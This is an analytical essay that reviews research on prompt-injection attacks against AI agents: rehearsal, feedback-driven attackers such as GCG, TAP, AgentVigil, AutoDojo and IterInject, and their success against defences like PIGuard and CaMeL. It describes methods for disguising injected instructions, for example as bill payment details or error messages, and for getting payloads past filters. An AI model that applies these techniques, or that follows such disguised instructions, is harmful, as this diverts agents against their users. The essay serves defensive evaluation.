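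SecAlign trains a model to prefer the user's instruction to an injected one. Rehearsal loses most of its value if the target has this training and the rehearsal model doesn't. The loss is much smaller when only the rehearsal model has it. RL-Hammer attackers trained against the SecAlign versions succeeded 97% of the time on undefended GPT-OSS-20B and 99% on undefended Llama. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target has such a defence would therefore do better to rehearse against a model that has it, provided that some payloads get through.

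Calculating the share recovered also assumes that rehearsal on the target is the best rehearsal available, which is false when that rehearsal fails. Against Shilov and colleagues' own defence on GPT-OSS-20B, for example, the share recovered by the attacker trained on SecAlign would be more than 300%.

### How prepared attacks age

*Climbing the Hill* measured how much effectiveness a prepared attack loses when the provider updates the model. It took an attacker trained against Muse-Spark-1.2 and ran it against version 1.3, which Meta says resists injection better. With a single payload, the attacker's success rate fell from 61.9% to 45.4%, so it kept about three quarters of its success. With ten payloads, the rate fell from 82.3% to 73.9%.

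Some of that drop probably occurred because the new model is more resistant, and some because the attacker was closely fitted to the old one. The success rate of the attacker that had never trained on any Muse model fell by a larger proportion, from 14.2% to 6.7%. That attacker wasn't fitted to the old model, so its decline suggests that the new version is more resistant. The researchers did not train an attacker on version 1.3, so the results don't show how much of the loss a new rehearsal would recover.

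New tasks can also weaken a prepared attack when the model stays the same. Attackers trained only on AgentDyn's software-development tasks were less successful on AgentDojo. Against Luna, the success rate of a single payload was 66.3% on AgentDyn and 41.7% on AgentDojo. Against Terra, it was 18.3% and 10.4%. The benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as subject, so these gaps are only a rough measure of the effect of unfamiliar tasks. None of these experiments changes only the system message, which a product's developer can rewrite at any time.

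Whether an attack keeps working after the target model is updated also depends on what the attacker kept. A newsletter can't change after it goes out, but an attacker who kept a store of strategies or a trained attacker model can use it to write a new payload for the next one. If such payloads still succeed occasionally against the updated model, the attacker can resume training from there instead of starting again.

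## What does an attacker do with feedback?

In a closed-loop attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes one or more payloads, scores them by how the target responded, selects the most promising, and uses the results to write the next ones. If the newsletter's author could read the subscribers' summaries, they might send three drafts, notice that one got an agent to mention fruit, and base the next three on that draft. The type of feedback determines how much the attacker can do at each step.

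| Feedback | How the attacker proposes payloads | How the attacker scores them |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Calculates which changes look most promising | By the probability of the desired response |
| Token probabilities | Guesses, or tries changes at random | By the same probability, which reveals even tiny improvements |
| The target's text | Rewrites the payload to address the reason for a refusal | By judging how close the response came |
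| A partial-progress score | Builds on near misses | By the score |
| Success only | Varies payloads that have worked somewhere | By counting successes over many attempts |

### GCG: gradients and probabilities

GCG needs a response to aim for, such as a sentence in which the agent announces that it will carry out the attacker's instruction. If y is that response and p is the payload, GCG tries to minimise the loss

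L(p) = −ln P(y | p)

At each step, the search uses the gradient to choose a batch of promising token swaps, runs them on the model, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The loss starts to fall long before the attack works. For example, a swap that raises the probability of the target output y from one in a million to one in 100,000 lowers the loss by 2.3, even though the agent still ignores the payload.

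Hofer and colleagues used GCG to adjust 30 tokens, half before the attacker's instruction and half after it. Each search tried 256 candidates at each of 800 steps, or about 205,000 in total. The resulting payloads succeeded 23.0% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

The researchers also tried choosing the swaps at random instead of using gradients, while still using the probabilities to decide which swap to keep. On two of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, this version succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG, so the attacker lost nothing in this test by giving up the gradients.

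### PAIR and TAP: reading the response

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, a method that needs neither gradients nor probabilities. One language model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of revision at once and dropping the weakest.

Hofer and colleagues' version of TAP starts from three drafts. At each of five levels, the attacker model writes three revisions of each surviving draft and the search keeps up to eight, which allows roughly a hundred candidates in total. The attacker model receives the agent's reply, the tools it called, and a score from 1 to 10, which a third model assigns according to how far the agent seemed to intend to follow the payload.

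TAP's payloads succeeded 44.6% of the time on Qwen3-4B, nearly twice GCG's rate, with far fewer candidates. Against GPT-5, they succeeded only 4.5% of the time. A variant that looked for one payload to cover many tasks did about as well, succeeding 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 4.7% on GPT-5. Over four separate searches, it succeeded at least once in 30% of the GPT-5 cases.

TAP's lead over GCG does not measure the value of reading the response. On Qwen3-4B, the first or second candidate often succeeded with a generic message claiming authority over the agent, before the search had much feedback to use. The attacker model's skill also mattered. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker model, the many-task variant's success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, even though the same feedback was available. Some attacker models refused to write attacks, and a few wrote payloads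 that warned the target about the attack.

The scores were also unreliable. Only 52.3% of the payloads that the scoring model rated as successful on Qwen3-4B actually succeeded. A search guided by such scores can favour payloads that score well but have no effect on the agent. Nasr and colleagues had the same problem in their automated attacks.

### How much a response reveals

Information theory offers a way to compare these kinds of feedback. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the target has one of K equally likely hidden configurations, and each response carries an average of I bits about which one it is. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a minimum number of queries for identifying the configuration with an error rate of at most ε:

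N ≥ [(1 − ε) · log₂ K − 1] / I

With 1,024 configurations and an error rate of 10%, the attacker needs at least 8/I queries, where I is the number of bits each response carries. That minimum is 8 queries if each response carries one bit, and about 100 if each carries 0.08 bits.

The researchers tested seven models with three kinds of attack: extracting a hidden system message, jailbreaking, and recovering text that a model had been made to forget. An attacker who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Seeing token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. The experiments did not include prompt injection, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how these types of feedback rank for that attack.

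Kaneko and Baldwin also state a simpler minimum, log₂(1/ε)/I, which can't be right for every case they apply it to. A response that settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers carries one bit, so one query is enough, but the formula would require at least 6.6 queries for an error rate of 1%. The measurements are still useful without the formula. In the attacks that used feedback, doubling the information per response roughly halved the number of queries.

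### Why rare success is hard to learn from

With success-only feedback, the information from an attempt depends on how often attempts succeed. If the probability of success is s, the outcome carries at most

H(s) = −s · log₂ s − (1 − s) · log₂(1 − s)

bits. This is 1 bit when s is 50%, about 0.47 when it is 10%, and about 0.08 when it is 1%. At 1%, a success is worth 6.6 bits because it is so surprising, but a failure is worth only about 0.015, and 99 attempts out of 100 fail. H(s) is also an upper limit. If a payload works on some runs and fails on others by pure chance, part of each outcome is noise.

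Yin and colleagues weight rare successes more heavily when they train PISmith. They explain that a success exposes a particular weakness the attacker can build on, while a failure shows that one wording didn't work but gives little idea of what would.

An attacker can avoid a long run of failures by starting from payloads that already work on some tasks or models. It can also score partial progress, as GCG does with probabilities, TAP with a ten-point scale, and IterInject with labels for different kinds of failure. All three require more information from the target than whether the attempt worked.

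In *Learning to Inject*, a separate language model compares each new payload with the best one so far, and the probability it assigns to the new one being better becomes part of the attacker model's reward. This lets the attacker model learn even while every attempt is failing. But the separate model is given only the two payloads, the attacker's goal and the user's task, not the target's response, so its comparisons help only if they correctly predict what works on the target.

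### AgentVigil: searching with success-only feedback

Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentVigil*, adapted a method from software testing called fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program many altered inputs to find one that breaks it. Their attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded. The search works on templates, which are payloads with blanks for details such as the attacker's goal:

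1. It picks a template from a collection, favouring those with high scores and those it has seldom tried.
2. A language model shortens, expands or rephrases the template, combines it with another, or writes a new one in the same style.
3. The agent runs on a sample of tasks with the new template in place.
4. The template's score is its success rate plus a bonus for succeeding on tasks where every earlier template had failed.

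The bonus measures partial progress across the set of tasks, since the attacker can't see progress within any one of them. A template with a mediocre success rate can still score well if it succeeds on tasks where no other template has.

AgentVigil tested three new templates in each of ten rounds against an agent built on o3-mini in AgentDojo. AgentDojo's handwritten payloads succeeded in 38% of cases. AgentVigil's templates succeeded in 63% before the search and 71% after it, so about three quarters of the improvement over the handwritten payloads came from a better starting collection. A case counts as a success if any template in the set works, so some of the remaining eight points may reflect a larger set.

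On new tasks, AgentVigil's five best templates together succeeded in 65% of cases, compared with 34% for the handwritten payloads. In a second benchmark, where agents built on GPT-4o use websites, the handwritten payloads scored 36% and the starting collection scored 54%. After ten rounds of ten new templates, the final set scored 70%.

Wang and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed. It improved much more slowly when it picked templates at random instead of by score, which is evidence that the feedback helped. The feedback helped less when the search started from poorer material, AgentDojo's handwritten payloads, and the search stopped improving after about four rounds.

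### AutoDojo: refining payloads by success counts

Ma and colleagues replace AgentVigil's search rules with a general-purpose language model. For each attacker goal, AutoDojo works as follows:

1. It tests some existing payloads on the defended agent. These are AgentDojo's standard fixed payload and payloads from two earlier attacks, RL-Hammer and TopicAttack. TopicAttack uses an invented conversation to lead gradually from the user's subject to the attacker's instruction.
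2. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a ranking of the best five payloads, with the number of cases each one compromised. It reasons about why some did better than others and what kind of defence might be in place.
3. Gemini writes one new payload. It may refine a leading payload, combine two of them, or switch to another style if recent attempts have stalled.
4. The agent runs on a set of user requests that lead it to the content containing the payload. The number of successes goes into the ranking, and the process returns to step 2.

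After six rounds, AutoDojo returns the best payload it has written. Each of the three sets of AgentDojo tasks in the experiment contains 16 to 21 user requests. If all the requests in a set lead the agent to the payload, six rounds take roughly 100 to 125 runs per goal, plus the tests of the starting payloads.

Running each payload on many cases makes success-only feedback much more informative. If a payload has an independent 10% chance of working on each of 20 cases, the number of successes carries about 2.4 bits of information, compared with 0.47 bits for a single case.

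### Results against ten defences

The main experiment covered 389 combinations of a user request and an attacker goal in banking, Slack and travel. These are the results for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. The last column shows how often the agent completed the user's task when there was no attack.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed payload | AutoDojo | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
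| Reminder | Adds a warning to tool results | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks where tool results begin and end | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Removes suspicious sentences | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Removes suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Removes suspicious sentences | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to remove injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
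| Progent | Limits tool calls to a policy based on the user's request | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Checks tool calls against a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | Plans from the user's request alone and checks where data came from | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive details that come from untrusted content | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

AutoDojo gained most against filters that look for text resembling an instruction. In one case Ma and colleagues describe, a user asks the agent to pay a bill. The fixed payload gives the agent an explicit command, and PIGuard removes nearly all of it. AutoDojo's version presents the attacker's account as an ordinary payment detail on the bill, PIGuard lets it through, and the agent pays the attacker. About three quarters of AutoDojo's 109 successes against PIGuard were in banking.

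The fixed payload usually did better where the defence was weak or absent. Ma and colleagues explain that its blunt commands are more effective when nothing filters them out. They also required AutoDojo to return a payload it had written itself, even if a starting payload scored higher, whereas a real attacker could use whichever worked best.

Progent, CaMeL and ROPE restrict what the agent can do, so rewording a payload helps the attacker much less. The figures for Progent and DRIFT may be slightly too low because both defences rely on a second language model, and the researchers used a cheaper one during the search than in the final test.

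The success rates were much lower on most newer models. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded 10.5% of the time on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5.1% on GPT-5.4-mini, 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The fixed payload never succeeded against PIGuard on any of them. On the longer tasks of AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo raised the success rate against PIGuard from 6.6% to 14.8%, while the rate against Progent fell from 15.2% to 12.7%.

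### Comparison with earlier attacks

Ma and colleagues gave four earlier methods (TopicAttack, RL-Hammer, PISmith and AgentVigil) the same number of runs on the GPT-4o-mini agent. The middle column shows the best result among these four methods for each row.

| Defence | Best earlier adaptive attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 18.1% | 28.0% |
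| Progent | 5.1% | 7.7% |

AutoDojo came first against every defence except DRIFT, where another method beat it, and ROPE, where it tied with PISmith. With no defence, however, the fixed payload scored 58.6%, higher than all five adaptive attacks. The gap between 52.4% and 23.1% therefore shows that AutoDojo is a better adaptive attack than its predecessors, but not that adapting helps when there is no defence.

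Giving each attack the same number of runs also favours AutoDojo, because RL-Hammer and PISmith normally train on many more attempts and AutoDojo starts with payloads from two of its four competitors. When the researchers trained RL-Hammer and PISmith for as long as their developers recommend, both improved against nearly every defence, and PISmith improved substantially. AutoDojo was still the strongest attack against eight defences.

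### Does more detailed feedback help?

In an appendix, Ma and colleagues vary what AutoDojo learns about the PIGuard-protected agent. In one version, the attacker sees whether the payload worked on each case and can optimise separately for each user request. The success rate on travel tasks, the hardest for AutoDojo, rose from 8.6% (12 of 140 cases) to 15.7% (22 of 140). Ma and colleagues don't state the overall rate for this version in their text. If the other results had stayed the same, the ten extra successes would have raised it from 28.0% to 30.6%.

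In another version, Gemini also received PIGuard's internal scores and, for each failed payload, whether PIGuard had removed it or the agent had ignored it. The overall success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. According to the researchers, Gemini optimised its payloads to get past the filter, and they were less effective at directing the agent.

An attacker can always ignore extra information, so the drop must come from how Gemini used it or from chance. The drop was 18 cases out of 389, and the researchers ran each version once. With the usual feedback, replacing Gemini with one DeepSeek model lowered the rate by 1.8 points, and replacing it with another lowered the rate by 3.1 points.

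Extra rounds made only a modest difference. AutoDojo reached 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Banking and Slack had levelled off by the sixth round, but travel made most of its gains later.

### Vaguely specified requests

Ma and colleagues sorted the user requests by how much they leave to outside content. Some state the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one given in the request. Others state the action but require the agent to look up some details, such as the amount to pay on a bill. The vaguest don't specify the action, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list.

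Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified cases, 31.1% of those with missing details, and 54.2% of those that left the action open. A payload doesn't need to look like an injected command if the user has already told the agent to follow the instructions in the content.

The last figure is 13 successes out of 24 cases, which came from only four user requests. AgentDyn has 114 such cases and shows the same order, with success rates of 5.5%, 15.7% and 26.3%. One of its three sets of tasks, on daily life, showed no clear pattern when the agent had no defence. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent followed similar steps there however the user worded the request, and so encountered the payload about as often.

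The pattern does not depend on feedback. With no defence, the fixed payload succeeded 43.3%, 63.9% and 87.5% of the time in the three AgentDojo groups. An attacker who never sees a response could exploit the pattern by placing the payload where users tend to send agents for instructions, such as a shared task list.

### Why success counts help AutoDojo

The fixed-list result implies that an attacker with a single target gains nothing from learning that an attempt failed. AutoDojo differs because it searches for one payload that works on many cases. A payload that works on 3 of 20 cases doesn't end the search, and the next payload can depend on whether the score was 0, 3 or 9. The attacker can't know the score beforehand, so one fixed list can't reproduce the whole search.

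Gemini also can't work out the best fixed list in advance, because it can't predict how well each payload would do against an unknown defence. The counts let it correct a poor guess. For example, it might start with a direct command and, after every version scores zero, switch to text that looks like part of the document.

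## Is the gain due to feedback or to more attempts?

In most comparisons, the closed-loop attacker gets more attempts than the open-loop one. More attempts raise the chance of success even if the attacker ignores every response. If the pineapple prank works after ten issues, it might be because the newsletter's author improved the wording, or because a weak wording had ten chances to work.

### What repetition alone produces

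If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A payload that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in fifty.

This baseline helps interpret the success rates that AI developers publish. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Repeated attempts could raise the success rate this much even if the attacker learned nothing from earlier ones. If every test case were equally hard and every attempt independent, a 4.7% success rate would grow to 38.2% after ten attempts and 99.2% after 100.

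The reported rates are lower than the baseline because some cases are harder than others. Suppose one agent obeys a payload 10% of the time and another never does, so the average success rate for one attempt is 5%. After fifty attempts, the first agent has almost certainly obeyed and the second still hasn't, so the average is about 50%. It would be about 92% if both agents obeyed 5% of the time. Further successes against the first agent don't raise the average, because each agent is counted only once. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, flattens as p rises, so its average over unequal cases can't exceed its value at the average p.

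A simple mixture of cases reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures. If 63% of the cases had a success rate of about 7.5% per attempt and the rest were impossible, the overall rates would be 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%. Other mixtures would fit too, but this one shows that an attacker who learned nothing could produce the reported curve.

A curve above the baseline would be more informative, though it still wouldn't prove that the attacker learned from responses. If one payload works on half of all agents and another works on the other half, each succeeds 50% of the time, and trying both always succeeds. An attacker who chose both payloads in advance would therefore exceed the two-attempt baseline of 75% without any feedback.

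### The attacks behind the Opus 4.5 figures

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, this test used Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The benchmark is a fixed set of attacks that participants in Gray Swan's first competition developed against other models and that worked on several of them. The attacker therefore could not learn from the model's responses, and the curve shows the effect of trying more attacks from the set.

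Some readers have misidentified the figures. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to attacks in coding environments by Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. VentureBeat also connects the curve to Shade and describes an attacker that learns from its failures.

Shade does adapt, using a combination of search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. But the system card reports its results separately, and they are much lower. In coding environments, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200 attempts when Opus 4.5 used extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%.

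The word "adaptive" adds to the confusion. In a separate account of its browser defences, Anthropic uses it for a "Best-of-N" attacker that tries and combines known techniques and gets 100 attempts in each environment. "Best of N" normally means making N attempts and counting the attack as successful if any of them works, which requires no feedback.

### Newer attempt curves

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 replaces the old benchmark because Claude models had nearly perfect scores on it. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition, again chosen because they worked on several models. The table compares results from both cards with the baseline.

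| Test | Target | One attempt | More attempts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older fixed pool | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Newer fixed pool | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| Newer fixed pool | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Newer fixed pool | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Shade, coding | Claude Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% after 200 | 45% |
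| Shade, coding | Claude Opus 4.5, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% after 200 | 75% |

Every result, including those for Shade, is below the baseline. Unequal difficulty can therefore hide any gain an adaptive attacker makes from learning, and we can't tell from the shape of such a curve whether an attacker is learning or just working through a list.

The Opus 5 card also shows how much scenarios can differ in difficulty. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. With thinking on and no added safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the scenarios had been equally hard, about nine would have had at least one success. In coding, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and 13 of 40 scenarios had at least one success, compared with about 27 if all had been equally hard.

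Anthropic presents these as tests of attackers who refine their attacks by interacting with the model. But in the coding test, Shade had optimised its attacks on earlier models in the same 40 scenarios before Anthropic transferred it to the newer models. Much of its preparation therefore took place before it attacked the newer models. The computer-use attacker optimised directly against the test cases. Anthropic calls both tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers seldom know the target deployment, and they risk detection with each new attempt.

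### Success round by round

A better way to look for learning is to measure the success rate of each successive attempt on only the cases the attacker has not yet beaten. Without learning, this rate should stay level or fall, because the easy cases drop out first. A rise means later attempts were better than earlier ones.

The data on this question come from *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), in which one language model attacks another, the defender, in 21 scenarios. One defender reviews code and should not approve a vulnerable example. Another extracts action items from a meeting transcript and should not include a certain account number. A third is a coding assistant whose context contains a previous user's password. The attacker writes part of the defender's input, such as a section of the transcript, and software checks the defender's output.

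Each battle lasts up to 15 rounds and stops at the first success. The attacker has a record of its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the results of the check, while the defender starts every round without any record of earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. There were five battles for each pairing in each scenario, 945 in total.

In the first round, the attackers never succeeded against Opus or GPT-5.4 and succeeded against Gemini in 1.0% of battles. Within 15 rounds, they had succeeded against Opus in 7.9% of battles, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini in 16.8%. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%. A broader success check, which looks for forbidden text anywhere in the output, raises the total from 108 successes to 152.

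The cumulative totals that Jain and colleagues report give these approximate rates for each stage of a battle:

| Rounds | New successes | Success rate per round in unfinished battles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 2–3 | 32 | 1.7% |
| 4–5 | 13 | 0.7% |
| 6–10 | 37 | 0.8% |
| 11–15 | 23 | 0.5% |

The rate rises about fivefold after the first round, which is too much to be chance. It then falls, probably because the remaining battles are harder, and possibly because the attackers run out of good ideas. Over 15 rounds, the attackers won 11.4% of all battles. Fifteen independent attempts at the first-round rate would have won about 4.7%, so this curve, unlike the developers' curves, is above the baseline.

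The low starting point is partly a result of the design. The researchers revised the scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which favours scenarios where the first attempt fails. The first-round figures also come from battles that could continue for another 14 rounds, and an attacker with only one attempt might have made a bolder one.

### Taking away the attacker's history

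The rise after round one could come from the defender's replies, or just from the attacker trying something different the second time. Jain and colleagues ran a second experiment that gave two groups of attackers up to 15 attempts. One group kept its history, and the other wrote each attempt without seeing the previous rounds. The attackers with a history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without one won none.

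The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, although with 36 battles the true success rate of the second group could be as high as 9.6%. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the attacker had supplied repaired code, and the reviewer was arguably right to approve it. Without those two, the count is 11 wins to none. Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins, and GPT-5.4 won only two of its 18 battles with the same kind of history.

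More attempts were clearly not enough by themselves, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the attackers without a history couldn't see their own earlier attempts, as well as the defender's replies and the results of the check. A language model that can't see what it has already written may write much the same thing 15 times. The defenders in this test were Opus and GPT-5.4, and in the main experiment no first attempt had succeeded against either of them in 630 battles, so we should expect an attacker who keeps making first attempts to lose almost every time.

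A third group, which could see its own earlier attempts but nothing from the defender, would separate these effects. It could avoid repeating itself and infer that every attempt had failed, since the battle was still going. By the fixed-list result, an attacker who knows only this can't do better than the best list written beforehand. Any lead over this group would come from the content of the replies and the other results of the check.

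The test has other limits. The researchers selected three of the 21 scenarios and, in each group, ran only three battles for each combination of scenario, attacker and defender. No defender used real tools, so a success is a forbidden output, not a completed action. The attackers also read every reply in full, unlike most email senders.

### The attacker's skill and instructions

The same amount of feedback helps some attackers much more than others. In the main experiment, Opus won 16.8% of its battles as the attacker, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%, although all three had the same defenders, scenarios and number of rounds. Jain and colleagues ran a competition on a single model, gpt-oss-20b, in which participants supplied the software that controlled the attacker. Success rates varied by 23.3 percentage points between the attack programs.

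Instructions can matter even more. In another test, Opus attacked three defenders in three scenarios. It won 31 of 54 battles when its instructions correctly described a defender that started afresh each round. When the instructions wrongly described one continuous conversation, it won only two of 54 against the same defenders. If an experiment gives the closed-loop attacker better instructions as well as feedback, researchers could easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

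The same test varied whether the defender could remember previous rounds. With the original attacker instructions, memory cut the attacker's wins from 31 to 17. It reduced them from 13 to one in meeting transcripts, but only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario. With instructions written for a continuing conversation, the attacker won eight of 54 battles against defenders with memory. Repeated attempts may therefore be less effective against an email agent that remembers earlier messages than against one that reads each message on its own.

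Jain and colleagues also report that the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, but the pool had three times as many battles. Against Opus, the best attacker found 15 inputs in 105 battles and the pool found 25 in 315. At the same rate, the best attacker would have found about 45 in 315 battles. It would have found about 48 against GPT-5.4, where the pool found 30, and about 72 against Gemini, where the pool found 53. A varied pool may still find more kinds of weakness, but the count of distinct inputs doesn't show this, because it treats any difference in wording as a new input.

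### Replaying successful sequences

After a closed-loop attack succeeds, an attacker can resend the same payloads as a fixed list. Jain and colleagues took the sequence of inputs from each of 62 winning battles and replayed it unchanged three times against all three defenders, stopping if an input succeeded. The attacker saw nothing during these replays, so they were open-loop attacks.

When replayed on the model they had originally beaten, the sequences worked in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%). On the other two models, they worked in 44 of 372 (11.8%). Feedback had mainly helped the attacker find a sequence that suited the target, which then usually worked without further feedback. About a third of the replays on the original model failed, which suggests that chance had contributed to many of the original wins.

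These rates apply only to sequences that had already won once. The average was 11.8%, but rates differed widely between pairs of models. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. The Gray Swan competitions showed the same one-way pattern. Since 38 of the 62 sequences came from battles against Gemini, the weakest defender, a different selection of battles could have produced a noticeably higher or lower average.

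### Prepared templates and refinement

Feedback is also more useful to an attacker who starts with a good payload. Chen and colleagues tested IterInject with some of its parts removed, using InjecAgent cases and an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B. IterInject's templates disguise an instruction, for example as a false error message. Chen and colleagues based them on strategies from Gray Swan's second competition, so the templates already contain what other attackers learned from feedback on other models.

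| Version of the attack | Harmful actions (120 cases) | Completed data theft (128 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Original payload | 0% | 6.3% |
| Refinement only | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| Templates only | 24.2% | 18.8% |
| Templates and refinement | 66.7% | 34.4% |
| Templates, refinement and full history | 69.2% | 60.2% |

For harmful actions, templates and refinement together achieved far more than the 42.5% sum of their separate gains. One explanation is that feedback helps most when a payload is already close to working, since a small correction may then be enough. Prior knowledge can also help without live feedback, as when SAVOR's single rehearsed attempt beat methods that could revise theirs.

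However, the combined version can also make many more attempts. Refinement alone starts from one payload and gets up to ten rounds. The combined version can refine each of ten templates for up to ten rounds, which allows at most about 100 attempts per case, though it abandons a template after several rounds without progress. Chen and colleagues report an average of 2.45 rounds of refinement for the combined version and 3.94 for refinement alone, but these averages don't show how many templates the attacker used in each case.

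The missing control is an attacker with the same templates, language model and number of attempts that writes each variation without knowing how the agent responded to the earlier ones. If this attacker also reached about 67%, the gain would be due to the extra attempts. If it stayed near 24%, most of the gain would be due to feedback.

The last two rows of the table come closer to a fair comparison because both versions have the same limit on rounds. One version of the attacker sees only the latest payload and the feedback on it, while the other also sees all the earlier payloads and feedback. Adding this history raised the number of completed data thefts from 44 to 77 out of 128 but added only three successes for harmful actions. Data theft takes two steps, finding the information and sending it out, so a record of which step had worked before may be especially useful. As in the experiment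 by Jain and colleagues, the history contains the attacker's own payloads as well as the feedback. Each figure comes from a single run.

Chen and colleagues also compared IterInject with their reconstruction of AgentVigil, whose only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded. On AgentDojo, the average success rate across four target models was 21.7% for the benchmark's fixed payloads, 27.4% for AgentVigil and 31.0% for IterInject. IterInject's more detailed feedback may explain its lead over AgentVigil, but the methods also differ in how they write and select payloads. Of IterInject's 633 successes, 443 came from the initial payload, before there was any feedback to use.

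The imbalance in attempts is greatest in a test on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the researchers ran with a MiniMax model. The original payload and a single disguised payload, which a language model wrote without feedback, each achieved one of nine attack goals. Templates alone and refinement alone each achieved two, and the full method achieved five. The full method used 39 templates and could refine each one up to ten times, so it had up to 390 attempts at each goal, while the disguised payload had one.

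## Do defences that stop fixed attacks stop adaptive ones?

Researchers who study image classifiers faced this question first. As Ma and colleagues recount, many defences against altered images did well on fixed attacks, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that they broke once attackers adapted to them. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences whose developers had already run adaptive tests, so passing such a test is little evidence that a defence works if the attacker in the test is weak.

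Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did a similar exercise for language models in a 2026 USENIX Security paper. They report attack success rates above 90% against most of 12 published defences, although most of the 12 had shown rates near zero in their original tests.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The 12 defences work in four ways:

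- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks off trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds an automatically optimised instruction against jailbreaks.
- **Training.** StruQ and Meta SecAlign train a model on examples of injection, and Circuit Breakers trains it on examples of jailbreaks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor screen text for attacks.
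- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about.

The researchers chose whichever attacks seemed most likely to work against each defence. The attacks differed in all three of the things that "adaptive" can mean:

| Attack | Feedback | Knowledge of the defence | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based (GCG, on RPO only) | The model's internals and loss | Not specified | Not specified |
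| Reinforcement learning | The defended system's output, and a score based partly on token probabilities | The methods section of the defence's paper | 32 sessions of five attempts per case |
| Search by a language model | The agent's output, a rating from 1 to 10, and any detector's verdict and confidence score | Varied in the tests on MELON | Up to 800 per case |
| People | A live view of the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and whether the attack worked | None: participants did not know whether a defence was present | Repeated submissions from over 500 people |

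All four attackers had far more feedback than the newsletter's author would get. An attacker can get the detector's confidence score in rehearsal if the detector is public, as PromptGuard is, so access to that score is more realistic than it may seem.

Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack four of the defences. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model carry out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. All its early attempts on Data Sentinel failed, but midway through training it found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them. The researchers checked successes by hand because an attacker can learn to exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, their attacker found that repeating a string many times earned a high score, but this was not evidence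 about the defence's strength.

### Results on agents

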